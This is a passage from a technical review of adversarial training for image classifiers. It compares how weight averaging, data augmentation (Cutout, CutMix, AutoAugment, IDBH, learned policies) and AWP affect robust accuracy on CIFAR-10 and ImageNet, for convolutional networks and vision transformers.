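*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) studied this relationship in ordinary training on seven tasks, including image classification, translation and speech recognition. Averaged networks reached a target score in about 78% of the usual number of steps, and performed much like networks whose learning rate had fallen sooner. In a speech recognition test, averaging gave large gains when the learning rate stayed high, but almost none by the end of training when the rate fell to zero. Averaging over about 1% of training gave the largest speedup, and much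 longer averages helped less.

Rebuffi and colleagues lowered the learning rate only once, by a factor of ten, which leaves some noise in the weights for averaging to remove. A network trained without augmentation may overfit so early that its best checkpoint comes before this drop, while the weights are still very noisy. Averaging would then remove much more noise, which would explain the gain of 7.5 points, though this is a conjecture.

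Noise could also help explain why MixUp gained up to 5.79 points from averaging, more than CutMix did. Rice and colleagues had found that robust accuracy varied more from epoch to epoch with MixUp than with Cutout. But noise and diversity partly overlap as explanations, because random movements in the weights are one reason snapshots make different mistakes.

### Flatter regions of the loss

Izmailov and colleagues attribute the benefit of averaging to the shape of the loss around the final weights. They found that a constant or cyclical learning rate moves a network around the edge of a region of good weights, and that the average lies nearer the centre. The test loss has a similar shape to the training loss but is slightly shifted, so weights near the edge for the training loss may fall outside the good region for the test loss, while weights near the centre are probably still inside it.

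In an experiment on CIFAR-100, the final weights of an averaged network and an ordinary one were moved in ten random directions. The averaged network's weights could move much further before its test error rose by a given amount. Its training loss was slightly higher than the ordinary network's, but its test error was lower.

Flatness also correlates with robustness in adversarial training. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured how much the robust loss changes when the weights change. The loss became much less flat during robust overfitting, so early stopping in effect selects flatter weights. Models trained with AWP, TRADES, AutoAugment or extra unlabelled images also had flatter weights and higher robustness. These are correlations, so overfitting could make the loss sharper without that sharpness causing the drop in test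 accuracy.

Flatness does not guarantee better results. Izmailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which a training method designed to find flat regions succeeded in finding them but reached about the same test accuracy as ordinary training. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022) cites an argument that averaging may improve test performance regardless of the shape of the loss.

The link between averaging and flatness becomes clearer if the earlier approximation is taken one step further. Let $L$ be the loss on test images and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature at $\bar\theta$. Where the loss is smooth enough,

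$$\sum_k a_k L(\theta_k) \approx L(\bar\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k a_k(\theta_k-\bar\theta)^{\top} H\,(\theta_k-\bar\theta)$$

If the loss curves upwards between the versions being averaged, the averaged network has a lower loss than those versions do on average. In a completely flat region, $H$ would be zero and averaging would not lower the loss. Flatness therefore cannot directly cause the gain, although a wide region lets the versions spread out without any of them reaching a very high loss.

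This formula also shows that the ensemble and flatness explanations overlap. If the outputs are nearly linear in the weights, the curvature term depends on how much the versions' predictions differ. Averaging good versions then helps more when they disagree more.

Augmentation could also make the loss flatter around the weights. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* argues that a small change to the weights can have the same effect on a network's output as a small change to the image. Training on all the nearby variants of each image should then also keep the loss low for nearby weights. But the paper's theorem requires an augmentation that can produce every image within some distance of the original. CutMix, which gained the most over pad-and-crop, cannot do this because it leaves all pixels outside the patch unchanged, so the theorem does not cover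 it.

### Sensitivity to individual training images

Another explanation starts from algorithmic stability, or how much the outcome of training depends on any one example. Suppose a developer trains a network twice, on datasets of $n$ images that differ in only one image. Training is uniformly stable if the two networks' expected losses on any image differ by at most a small amount. The expected gap between training and test loss is then at most that amount.

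Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, build on a bound for adversarial training with $T$ update steps:

$$\text{gap} \le O\big(T^q\epsilon + T^q/n\big), \qquad 0<q<1$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the size of the allowed perturbation. The term $T^q/n$ also appears in ordinary training and shrinks with more data. The term $T^q\epsilon$ comes from the attack. The worst perturbation can change suddenly as the weights move, which puts sharp bends in the loss. The $T^q\epsilon$ term grows with longer training and does not shrink with more data, so Xiao and colleagues suggest it may cause robust overfitting.

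They designed a training method that removes this term. It uses two sets of weights, $w$ and $u$, and adds a penalty to the loss $h$ for the distance between them:

$$h(w) + \tfrac{p}{2}\lVert w-u\rVert^2$$

The method updates $w$ to lower this sum, then moves $u$ part of the way towards $w$. This second step averages the weights, and $u$ gives the final network. As $p$ approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the method becomes ordinary weight averaging. Xiao and colleagues prove that their method is stable under certain conditions, but the proof does not extend to ordinary averaging. It also assumes a limit on how sharply the loss can curve downwards, which real networks may not satisfy.

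With this method, robust accuracy no longer fell late in training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a Wide ResNet-28-10.

| Loss | Extra images | Standard method | Stable method | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | No | 50.80% | 51.66% | 0.86 |
| Plain adversarial | Yes | 58.41% | 59.14% | 0.73 |
| TRADES | No | 51.91% | 55.23% | 3.32 |
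| TRADES | Yes | 59.45% | 62.76% | 3.31 |

For each loss, the gain was nearly the same with and without the extra images. Xiao and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting and lack of data contribute separately to the gap, so the gains from fixing each add up. However, they used 70% extra images in each batch but took the standard results from Gowal and colleagues, who used 50%. Gowal and colleagues had found that increasing the share from 50% to 70% adds 0.95 points by itself. That is more than the 0.73-point gain for the plain loss with extra images, so the stable method may have added nothing in that case.

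The bound also does not explain why averaging and augmentation work so well together. CutMix's lead over pad-and-crop was about 0.7 points without averaging and 3.06 points with it. If CutMix acted like extra data, its lead should have been about the same in both cases. The bound is only an upper limit on the gap, so it allows this interaction but gives no reason to expect it.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

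If the ensemble explanation is right, averaging the weights of several snapshots should give about the same robust accuracy as averaging their predictions. Rebuffi and colleagues averaged the predictions of separately trained networks, which doesn't test this. A better test would take snapshots from one CutMix run and attack both the weight-averaged network and the ensemble of snapshots. If the weight-averaged network were clearly more robust, combining different predictions could not be the whole explanation. Repeating the test with pad-and-crop would show whether CutMix's snapshots are more diverse.

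Researchers could test the role of noise by training with and without averaging while gradually lowering the learning rate to zero. If averaging mainly removes noise, most of its benefit should disappear by the end of training. A three-point gain with CutMix then would be hard to explain by noise removal.

Flatness is harder to isolate because many changes to training affect it. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) makes the loss flatter without averaging weights, so researchers could compare averaged and unaveraged networks that are equally flat by Stutz and colleagues' measures. If flatness is what matters, the networks should be about equally robust.

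To test the stability explanation, researchers could train pairs of networks on datasets that differ in a few images, keeping the random choices in training the same. Averaging should make the two networks' losses more alike. If stability also explains why combining averaging with CutMix helps, the losses should be closest when researchers use both.

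## Is weight averaging necessary?

Heavier augmentation can improve on early stopping without weight averaging, but it has to suit adversarial training and the size of the network. The best schemes gain two to four points without averaging. Averaging usually adds about one more point, and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) can replace averaging. However, the first group to report a large gain without averaging measured most of that gain with PGD.

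### The dispute over AutoAugment

In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. At the end of training, robust accuracy under 100-step PGD was 44.86% with pad-and-crop and flips, 49.95% with Cutout added, and 55.18% with their version of AutoAugment, which also included pad-and-crop, flips and Cutout.

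They then added a consistency loss. At each training step, they augmented the same image in two random ways, $T_1$ and $T_2$, attacked each version separately, and penalised any difference between the two predictions:

$$\mathrm{JS}\Big(\hat f_\theta\big(T_1(x)+\delta_1\big),\; \hat f_\theta\big(T_2(x)+\delta_2\big)\Big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the distance between probability distributions, and $\hat f_\theta$ is a sharpened version of the network's prediction. The reasoning is that an attack reveals which wrong class the network rates most likely, and that this class should be the same for both versions of an image. When an attack succeeded, the network predicted the wrong class it had rated most likely for the clean image in 77% of cases. The consistency loss raised robust accuracy to 56.38%, while matching the predictions on unattacked images lowered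 it to 53.11%.

The gain over early stopping was much smaller under AutoAttack. At the best checkpoints, the full method beat pad-and-crop by 4.7 points under 100-step PGD but only 1.4 points under AutoAttack (49.05% compared with 47.63%). When Tack and colleagues combined the method with TRADES, the best checkpoint was 0.3 points worse than with TRADES alone. The gain was larger, 2.8 points, on a Wide ResNet-34-10 with the plain adversarial loss.

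Li and Spratling repeated the experiment with AutoAugment alone and tested it with both attacks. PGD again showed a clear gain late in training. Under AutoAttack, however, the PreActResNet-18 finished at 48.71%, compared with 48.21% for the best pad-and-crop checkpoint, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of the pad-and-crop score. On a narrow Wide ResNet, AutoAugment did worse than pad-and-crop. Li and Spratling concluded that the large PGD gain was misleading.

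Their objection concerns the comparison with early stopping. AutoAugment did prevent most of the robust overfitting, since pad-and-crop finished at only 42.46% under the same attack.

Carmon et al. and Gowal et al. found AutoAugment no better than pad-and-crop, or slightly worse. Li and Spratling suggest that the groups may have used different versions of AutoAugment. The earlier groups may have applied only the colour and shape changes and omitted Cutout, which the original includes. Network size could also matter. *AROID*, a later paper by Li, Spratling and a colleague, tested a Wide ResNet-34-10 without weight averaging. AutoAugment reached 54.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 52.26% for pad-and-crop. Cutout alone reached 52.89%, so it accounts for little of that gain.

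The training loss may be another reason for the conflict. With TRADES on a PreActResNet-18, *AROID* reports robust accuracy of 48.64% for AutoAugment and 49.10% for pad-and-crop. Addepalli and colleagues also used TRADES, and found that AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy even on a Wide ResNet-34-10. But TRADES can't explain the small drop that Gowal and colleagues found with the plain adversarial loss.

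### Cropshift and IDBH

Li and Spratling designed their own augmentation to be as varied as possible without being too hard for the network. Its first component, Cropshift, replaces pad-and-crop.

In pad-and-crop, the position of the window determines both what is lost and where the rest appears. If the window moves three pixels to the right, the image loses three columns on the left and everything else moves three pixels left. Cropshift makes these choices separately:

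1. Choose a strength $N$, the total number of rows and columns to remove, and divide it at random between rows and columns.
2. Divide the removed rows at random between top and bottom, and the removed columns between left and right.
3. Place the remaining region at a random position in a black frame of the original size.

With $N = 8$, Cropshift might remove three columns and five rows. This leaves a region 29 pixels wide and 27 high, which can sit in the middle of the frame or against any edge. The strength also controls hardness more precisely than in pad-and-crop, where a 4-pixel border can remove anything from no rows or columns to four of each.

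The full scheme is IDBH, short for "improved diversity and balanced hardness". On the PreActResNet-18, it has four steps:

1. Flip the image left to right with probability one half.
2. Apply Cropshift to ten images in eleven, with a random strength from 1 to 10.
3. Apply one random colour or shape operation, such as a change of brightness, a slight shear or a rotation of up to ten degrees.
4. Apply Random Erasing, which works like Cutout but removes a rectangle of random shape covering between 2% and 33% of the image. The strong version of IDBH does this to every image and the weak version to half of them.

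Li and Spratling chose these settings from 80 combinations. Each combination required a full run of adversarial training, and *AROID* puts the total at 413 hours on an A100 graphics processor. For the narrow Wide ResNet, the search led them to use a milder Cropshift and no erasing.

Without weight averaging, strong IDBH reached 50.74% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 49.99% at the end of training. Even its final checkpoint was 1.8 points better than the best pad-and-crop checkpoint. This is strong evidence that augmentation can improve on early stopping without averaging.

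The size of the gain is a little less certain. Li and Spratling picked checkpoints by their PGD accuracy on the test set, and if they chose the augmentation settings that way too, the best of 80 combinations will look slightly better than it is. Cropshift accounts for only part of the gain. Replacing it with pad-and-crop and retuning the strength lowered the best score from 50.74% to 50.15%.

### Averaging with Cutout, CutMix and IDBH

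Li and Spratling also repeated Rebuffi and colleagues' comparison with and without weight averaging. The table gives AutoAttack results for the PreActResNet-18, averaged over three runs, for the best checkpoint and then the final one.

| Augmentation | No averaging | With averaging | Change in best (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop with flips | 48.21% / 42.46% | 49.18% / 42.93% | +0.97 |
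| Cutout | 49.18% / 47.75% | 50.18% / 48.76% | +1.00 |
| CutMix | 49.73% / 48.09% | 50.57% / 47.50% | +0.84 |
| AutoAugment with Cutout | 49.15% / 48.71% | 49.53% / 49.59% | +0.38 |
| IDBH, weak | 50.34% / 48.94% | 51.73% / 49.88% | +1.39 |
| IDBH, strong | 50.74% / 49.99% | 51.49% / 50.77% | +0.75 |

CutMix with averaging beat pad-and-crop with averaging by 1.4 points, close to the 1.8 points that Rebuffi and colleagues found on a ResNet-18, so their practical result also holds on a small network.

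Li and Spratling did not reproduce the extra benefit of combining CutMix with weight averaging. In their runs, averaging helped CutMix no more than it helped pad-and-crop, so CutMix's lead was about the same with and without it. In DeepMind's experiments on a Wide ResNet-28-10, averaging had added 3.1 points with CutMix and only 0.8 with pad-and-crop. Li and Spratling's robust accuracy with CutMix also declined late in training, especially with averaging, whereas DeepMind's averaged CutMix network had kept improving.

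Batch size could explain some of this. Li and Spratling followed DeepMind's implementation of averaging but used batches of 128 images instead of 512. If they also kept the decay rate of 0.999, the average covered fewer epochs, which would have made CutMix less effective because it benefits from long averages.

Network size may matter too. On a Wide ResNet-34-10, *AROID* reports that averaging raised CutMix from 53.38% to 56.03% and pad-and-crop from 52.26% to 54.29%, so CutMix gained only 0.6 points more than pad-and-crop. DeepMind's use of TRADES and a different activation function could explain some of the remaining difference.

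These repeats also qualify the negative results from 2020. Without averaging, Cutout's best checkpoint was 0.97 points better than pad-and-crop's, whereas Rice and colleagues had found an exact tie. Li and Spratling used a 20-pixel square, a size Rice and colleagues had also tested. On the Wide ResNet-34-10, Cutout's lead was 0.63 points. Cutout therefore probably has a small benefit over early stopping that noisy PGD scores had hidden.

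On the narrow Wide ResNet, CutMix did worse than pad-and-crop even with averaging, reaching 45.27% compared with 45.71%. AutoAugment reached only 43.44%. The milder IDBH that Li and Spratling tuned for this network reached 46.15% without averaging and 46.70% with it. For a network this small, choosing a suitable augmentation mattered more than averaging the weights.

### Learning the augmentation during training

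IDBH applies the same random scheme to every image from the first epoch to the last. *AROID* instead trains a second network, the policy network, to choose augmentations for each image while the classifier trains. For every image, the policy network gives probabilities for different flips, crops, colour or shape changes, and erased areas. It learns to favour augmented images $\hat x$ that score highly on

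$$\big[\ell(\hat x+\delta)-\ell(\hat x)\big]-\lambda\,\big[\ell_0(\hat x)-\ell_0(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is how much an attack $\delta$ raises the classifier's loss on the augmented image. The second is how much augmentation raises the loss $\ell_0$ of a fixed network trained without augmentation. The policy network is therefore trained to produce images that are easy to attack but still recognisable, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between these two goals. A further penalty stops it from always using a few operations or abandoning others.

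At each update, the method tries eight augmentations of an image and makes those with above-average scores more likely. Learning the policy took 9.5 hours for a PreActResNet-18, far less than the search for IDBH took.

On the Wide ResNet-34-10, this method reached 55.91% accuracy under AutoAttack without weight averaging, compared with 52.26% for pad-and-crop and 55.29% for IDBH. This was almost the same as CutMix with averaging (56.03%). Averaging raised this method's accuracy to 56.67%.

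On a PreActResNet-18, pad-and-crop gave 48.21%, choosing operations uniformly at random from the learned policy's set gave 49.18%, and the learned policy itself gave 50.57%. Variety alone added 0.97 points over pad-and-crop, and choosing suitable operations added another 1.39.

The original set did not include CutMix, so the researchers tested it separately on the Wide ResNet with 400 epochs of training. Without averaging, CutMix raised the best score from 55.56% to 56.44% and the final score from 53.33% to 55.83%. With averaging, the best score stayed at 57.3%, but the final score rose from 55.05% to 57.14%, making the averaged network much less dependent on early stopping.

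### Changing the loss and learning rate

Liu (2023), in *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline*, combined IDBH with two other changes in a recipe called SimpleAT. The learning rate rises from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero, instead of dropping in steps. A rescaled square loss replaces the cross-entropy:

$$k\,\big(f_y(x)-M\big)^2+\sum_{j\neq y} f_j(x)^2$$

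Here $f_j(x)$ is the network's output score for class $j$ before conversion into a probability, and $y$ is the correct class. The loss pushes the correct class's score towards a fixed value $M$ and the others towards zero. Cross-entropy, by contrast, keeps falling as the network becomes more confident about an image it already classifies correctly.

A ResNet-18 trained with IDBH, the new learning-rate schedule and cross-entropy loss reached 50.66% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 50.00% at the end of training. Replacing cross-entropy with the square loss raised both figures to 51.54%, so robust overfitting disappeared without weight averaging. Averaging still added 0.76 points on this network and 1.40 on a Wide ResNet, from 54.55% to 55.95%.

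SimpleAT's learning rate falls to zero, so these gains suggest that averaging does more than cancel noise in the weights. However, training without a square loss might give a different result.

Liu presents SimpleAT as better than IDBH on the Wide ResNet, but uses a score of 54.10% for IDBH. This matches the final checkpoint of Li and Spratling's run with weight averaging, while the best checkpoint of that run reached 57.70%. The evidence that SimpleAT beats early-stopped IDBH therefore comes only from the smaller network.

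### Separate layers for light and heavy augmentation

Addepalli and colleagues took a different approach in DAJAT (Diverse Augmentation-based Joint Adversarial Training). Instead of designing a milder augmentation, they changed how the network processes heavily augmented images. A batch-normalisation layer rescales a signal $g$ inside the network:

$$\hat g = \gamma\,\frac{g-\mu}{\sigma}+b$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the signal's mean and standard deviation over the current batch. During testing, they are running averages of those batch values. The network learns $\gamma$ and $b$. DAJAT keeps one set of these four values for pad-and-crop images and another for AutoAugment images, but uses the same other weights for both. It tests with only the pad-and-crop set, because those images are closer to ordinary photographs.

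In the recommended setup, each training step works as follows:

1. Make one pad-and-crop version and two AutoAugment versions of every image.
2. Attack each version separately, with two large steps instead of the usual ten small ones. The bound on the perturbation grows steadily during training until it reaches 8/255.
3. Use the pad-and-crop images to find the weight shift for AWP.
4. Average the TRADES loss over the three versions, and add a Jensen–Shannon penalty for differences between their unattacked predictions.
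5. Update the weights and their running average.

The table compares DAJAT with TRADES using pad-and-crop. All three rows include AWP and weight averaging. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | Epochs | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 110 | 80.41% / 49.67% | 85.10% / 55.87% |
| TRADES | 200 | 81.99% / 51.45% | 85.36% / 56.17% |
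| DAJAT | 110 | 85.99% / 51.48% | 88.90% / 56.96% |

A DAJAT epoch takes slightly less time than a TRADES epoch because DAJAT's attacks are shorter. With equal training time on the ResNet-18, DAJAT beat TRADES by 1.8 points in robust accuracy and 5.6 in clean accuracy. Training TRADES for 200 epochs closed the gap in robust accuracy but left it four points behind in clean accuracy. DAJAT's robust accuracy also improved with longer training and more attack steps, reaching 52.50% on the ResNet-18.

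Addepalli and colleagues then removed parts of the method on the ResNet-18 and tested the resulting models with the GAMA attack. The consistency penalty raised clean accuracy by about one point but changed robust accuracy by less than 0.2 points in either direction. This fits Tack and colleagues' finding that matching predictions on unattacked inputs does not improve robustness.

Separate batch-normalisation values mattered much more. With three AutoAugment versions per image, robust accuracy fell from 51.81% to 43.57% when all versions shared one set of values, and to 4.20% when the consistency penalty was also removed. Heavier augmentation does not always need separate values, though, since IDBH works with ordinary batch normalisation.

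The scheme also makes other augmentations much less harmful. RandAugment alone gave 44.66%, but adding a pad-and-crop version with its own batch-normalisation values raised this to 51.01%. MixUp improved from 45.07% to 50.18%, and Cutout from 50.14% to 51.40%. The best of these scores is only 0.10 points above the 51.30% from two pad-and-crop versions, so most of DAJAT's benefit from heavier augmentation on this network is in clean accuracy.

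### AWP in place of averaging

Like weight averaging, AWP makes the loss flatter around the weights. Combining AWP with augmentation therefore tests whether augmentation needs averaging in particular. The table gives the best AutoAttack score for each combination.

| Network and augmentation | Neither | Averaging | AWP | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, weak IDBH | 50.34% | 51.73% | 52.27% | 52.46% |
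| Wide ResNet-34-10, IDBH | 55.83% | 57.70% | 57.88% | 58.16% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10, learned by AROID | 55.91% | 56.67% | 56.98% | 57.03% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10, pad-and-crop | 52.26% | 54.29% | 54.34% | – |

The first two rows come from Li and Spratling and the last two from *AROID*. In the second row, the 55.83% is for strong IDBH and the other scores are for weak IDBH, so comparing them with the 55.83% does not isolate the effect of averaging or AWP.

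AWP did at least as well as averaging in every row, and adding averaging to AWP raised the score by at most 0.3 points. Addepalli and colleagues also found that averaging had little effect on top of AWP when they trained with pad-and-crop and TRADES for 110 epochs. It changed robust accuracy from 49.87% to 49.67% on a ResNet-18 and from 55.69% to 55.87% on a Wide ResNet-34-10. AWP and averaging therefore seem to provide much the same benefit. This also weakens the case for the ensemble explanation of averaging, since AWP does not combine different versions of a network.

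Augmentation remained useful with AWP. On the PreActResNet-18, weak IDBH with AWP scored 1.7 points higher than pad-and-crop with AWP, which reached 50.57%. On the Wide ResNet, the learned augmentation led by 2.6 points.

AWP was also much better at preventing robust overfitting. With weak IDBH and averaging, the Wide ResNet's robust accuracy fell from 57.70% to 54.10% by the end of training, but with AWP it fell only from 57.88% to 57.68%. A developer who uses AWP can therefore train to the end and lose little robust accuracy.

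The main advantage of averaging is that it adds almost no training time. When Addepalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 using TRADES with AWP, an epoch took 228 seconds with or without averaging. AWP, by contrast, needs extra passes through the network at every step. For a developer who already stops training early, averaging gives most of AWP's improvement with less computation.

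## Do the gains hold for other data, larger images and transformers?

Heavier augmentation also improves robustness when some classes have far fewer training images than others, even without weight averaging. On ImageNet, heavy augmentation lowered robust accuracy by more than nine points in one experiment and raised it by about five in another. The network's starting weights and architecture explain part of this difference. The role of weight averaging is much less clear on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

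### Classes with unequal numbers of images

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in every class. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* used smaller versions in which the class sizes differ. In the main version, the largest class has 50 times as many images as the smallest. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs against 10-step PGD with a bound of 8/255, using a loss that corrects for the imbalance:

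$$-\log\frac{n_y\,e^{z_y}}{\sum_i n_i\,e^{z_i}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's output score for class $i$, $n_i$ is the number of training images in that class, and $y$ is the correct class. The factor $n_i$ favours common classes during training, so the network has to learn higher scores for rare ones. It is left out at test time, which makes the network less biased towards common classes. This loss raised the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.76% to 31.78%.

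All seven augmentations in the study improved on the best score with light augmentation, by 0.7 points (AugMix) to 2.5 points (RandAugment). With RandAugment, the network reached 34.24% at its best checkpoint and 33.44% at the end of training, still 1.7 points above the best score with light augmentation. On a Wide ResNet-34-10, AutoAugment raised the best score from 32.80% to 37.15%.

The paper contrasts these gains with the early failures on balanced data, but the difference is probably one of degree, since Li and Spratling gained about 1 to 1.5 points from Cutout, AutoAugment and CutMix on ordinary CIFAR-10. The benefit of RandAugment also did not grow steadily with the imbalance. It was 1.4 points when the largest class was 10 times the size of the smallest, 1.0 at 20 times, 2.5 at 50 times and 2.0 at 100 times.

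RandAugment draws from a pool of 14 operations, one of which leaves the image unchanged. When the researchers allowed one operation at a time, only contrast changes improved robust accuracy. They then drew random pools of different sizes, with five trials for each size. Larger pools gave better results, which suggests that variety helps.

The choice of operations seems to matter as well as their number. A pool of 11 operations reached only 32.12%, barely above light augmentation. Adding three operations that did harm when used alone raised the score to 34.24%.

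### Vision transformers and ImageNet

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. Its attention layers combine information from all the patches, however far apart they are. A convolutional network starts by combining neighbouring pixels, which builds in the assumption that nearby pixels are related. A transformer has to learn such relationships from its training images, so in ordinary training developers usually use heavy augmentation, very large datasets or both.

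In the studies below, heavy augmentation means some combination of RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix and Random Erasing. ImageNet has more than 1.2 million training images, which these networks process at 224 by 224 pixels. The usual bound on the adversarial perturbation is 4/255. Adversarial training takes so much compute at this scale that researchers often use attacks of only one or two steps.

### Training from random weights

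Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, trained DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million weights, on ImageNet for 100 epochs against one-step PGD. With RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix at full strength from the start, training collapsed, and the network reached only about 4% robust accuracy under 5-step PGD. They concluded that images that were both augmented and attacked were too hard to learn.

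They then increased the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, for example raising RandAugment's strength from 1 to 9. DeiT-S then reached about 44% accuracy under the same attack and 35.50% under AutoAttack. A ResNet-50 also trained unstably with heavy augmentation, and some runs collapsed completely.

Preventing a collapse does not show that heavy augmentation improves robustness. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S without heavy augmentation, robust accuracy under 100-step PGD fell by 8.4 points to 31.9%. But they also changed the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, from AdamW to SGD, and they name this as another likely cause of the drop.

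In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) recommend light augmentation instead. They first trained XCiT-N12, a small transformer with 3 million weights, on 100 ImageNet classes, using a one-step attack. They tested all 16 combinations of MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing, each added to random crops, flips and colour changes. The table shows robust accuracy under the first attack in AutoAttack for the eight combinations without Random Erasing.

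| Added to light augmentation | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.78% | 39.22% |
| MixUp | 61.04% | 38.56% |
| CutMix | 61.62% | 36.30% |
| RandAugment | 65.34% | 37.64% |
| MixUp and CutMix | 62.04% | 38.18% |
| MixUp and RandAugment | 57.16% | 36.74% |
| CutMix and RandAugment | 56.64% | 32.92% |
| All three | 57.60% | 36.06% |

None of the 16 combinations beat light augmentation, although Random Erasing alone tied with it. CutMix, which had worked best for DeepMind on CIFAR-10, did the most damage of the four when used alone. MixUp lowered robust accuracy in all four comparisons without CutMix but raised it in all four with CutMix. It probably helped there because training software commonly applies only one of the two to each batch, so adding MixUp makes CutMix less frequent.

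Debenedetti and colleagues then trained XCiT-S12, which has 26 million weights, on the full ImageNet dataset for 110 epochs, changing the recipe one step at a time. With heavy augmentation, the model reached 28.70% accuracy under AutoAttack. Gradually increasing the size of the perturbations over the first ten epochs raised this to 29.36%, and switching to light augmentation raised it to 38.78%. Making weight decay ten times stronger raised it to 41.78%. Adding Random Erasing to the finished recipe lowered it to 40.60%.

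The switch to light augmentation changed nothing else, so it is strong evidence that heavy augmentation can do serious harm. The group's comparisons on other networks are weaker evidence because they changed several parts of the recipe at once. The light recipe raised DeiT-S from 32.70% to 37.90% and PoolFormer-M12, a related design without attention, from 34.08% to 34.72%. ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, failed to train with heavy augmentation but reached 44.44% with the light recipe.

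DeiT-S did well with light augmentation when Debenedetti's group kept AdamW, so the 8.4-point drop that Bai's group saw earlier probably came largely from the optimiser. The light recipe beat gradually increased heavy augmentation by 2.4 points on DeiT-S. But stronger weight decay alone had added 3.0 points on XCiT-S12, so the weight decay could explain the whole lead.

### Starting from a pretrained network

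Adversarial training can also start from a network that has already had ordinary training. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this with ViT-B and Swin-B, two transformers with nearly 90 million weights each. After ordinary training on ImageNet, they trained the networks for 40 epochs against 10-step PGD with a bound of 8/255.

On CIFAR-10, training with CutMix, MixUp or both made ViT-B more robust to 20-step PGD, but RandAugment made it less robust. Swin-B showed a similar pattern on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Mo and colleagues conclude that suitable augmentation helps transformers without weight averaging, whereas convolutional networks need averaging to benefit. The later CIFAR-10 results contradict the claim about convolutional networks.

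The gains were modest. Two other experiments in the paper appear to differ only in augmentation. With CutMix and MixUp together, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.7 points higher for ViT-B on CIFAR-10 (49.06%, up from 48.33%) and 1.6 points higher for Swin-B, but ViT-B's clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. On Imagenette, robust accuracy rose by 2.8 and 0.6 points, but all the scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test set of only 500 images, small enough that chance could easily produce differences of that size.

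In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) ran a larger comparison on the full dataset. They trained ConvNeXt-T, ViT-S and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which has a transformer's overall layout but uses convolutions instead of attention. They also tried two kinds of stem, the part of the network that first processes the image. The standard stem cuts the image into separate patches, while the convolutional stem shrinks it in several steps with small overlapping filters.

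The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack. All runs used a two-step attack, and all but those in the first column of scores started from pretrained networks.

| Network | Random start, light, 50 epochs | Pretrained, light, 50 epochs | Pretrained, heavy, 50 epochs | Pretrained, heavy, 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
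| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

At 50 epochs, heavy augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy by about five points with either stem, but made almost no difference to the other networks. The heavy recipe also included weight averaging and label smoothing, which replaces fully confident labels with slightly softer ones. When Singh and colleagues removed only label smoothing, robust accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points.

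ConvNeXt-T's gain from heavy augmentation depends on what counts as light augmentation. In this table it is random cropping alone, and heavy augmentation is 5.3 points better. When Singh's group added flips and colour changes, as Debenedetti's group had done, ConvNeXt-T with the convolutional stem reached 45.3%, and heavy augmentation was only 2.2 points better. ViT-S with the same stem reached 43.6% under this intermediate scheme, slightly less than with either cropping alone or heavy augmentation.

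Heavy augmentation also affected robustness to attacks not used in training. Under an $\ell_2$ attack with a bound of 2, it lowered ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy from 42.4% to 38.1% with the standard stem, but raised it from 42.4% to 47.8% with the convolutional stem. So an augmentation that makes a network more robust to one kind of perturbation may make it less robust to another.

### Why the ImageNet results differ

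The starting weights matter for ConvNeXt-T. Debenedetti's and Singh's groups both failed to train it from random weights with heavy augmentation, whereas a pretrained ConvNeXt-T gained several points with it. A pretrained network can already classify clean images, so it has less to learn at once. Most of the pretrained networks in Singh's study had also already been trained with heavy augmentation in ordinary training, before adversarial training began.

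The evidence for transformers is less direct. A DeiT-S trained from random weights did about five points worse with heavy augmentation and the rest of the standard recipe, while a pretrained ViT-S did no worse with heavy augmentation. The two models have the same architecture, but the studies used different attacks, training lengths and weight decay. Pretraining is also not always necessary. Singh and colleagues cite another group's ViT-B that reached 53.5% with heavy augmentation and 300 epochs of adversarial training, apparently without pretraining.

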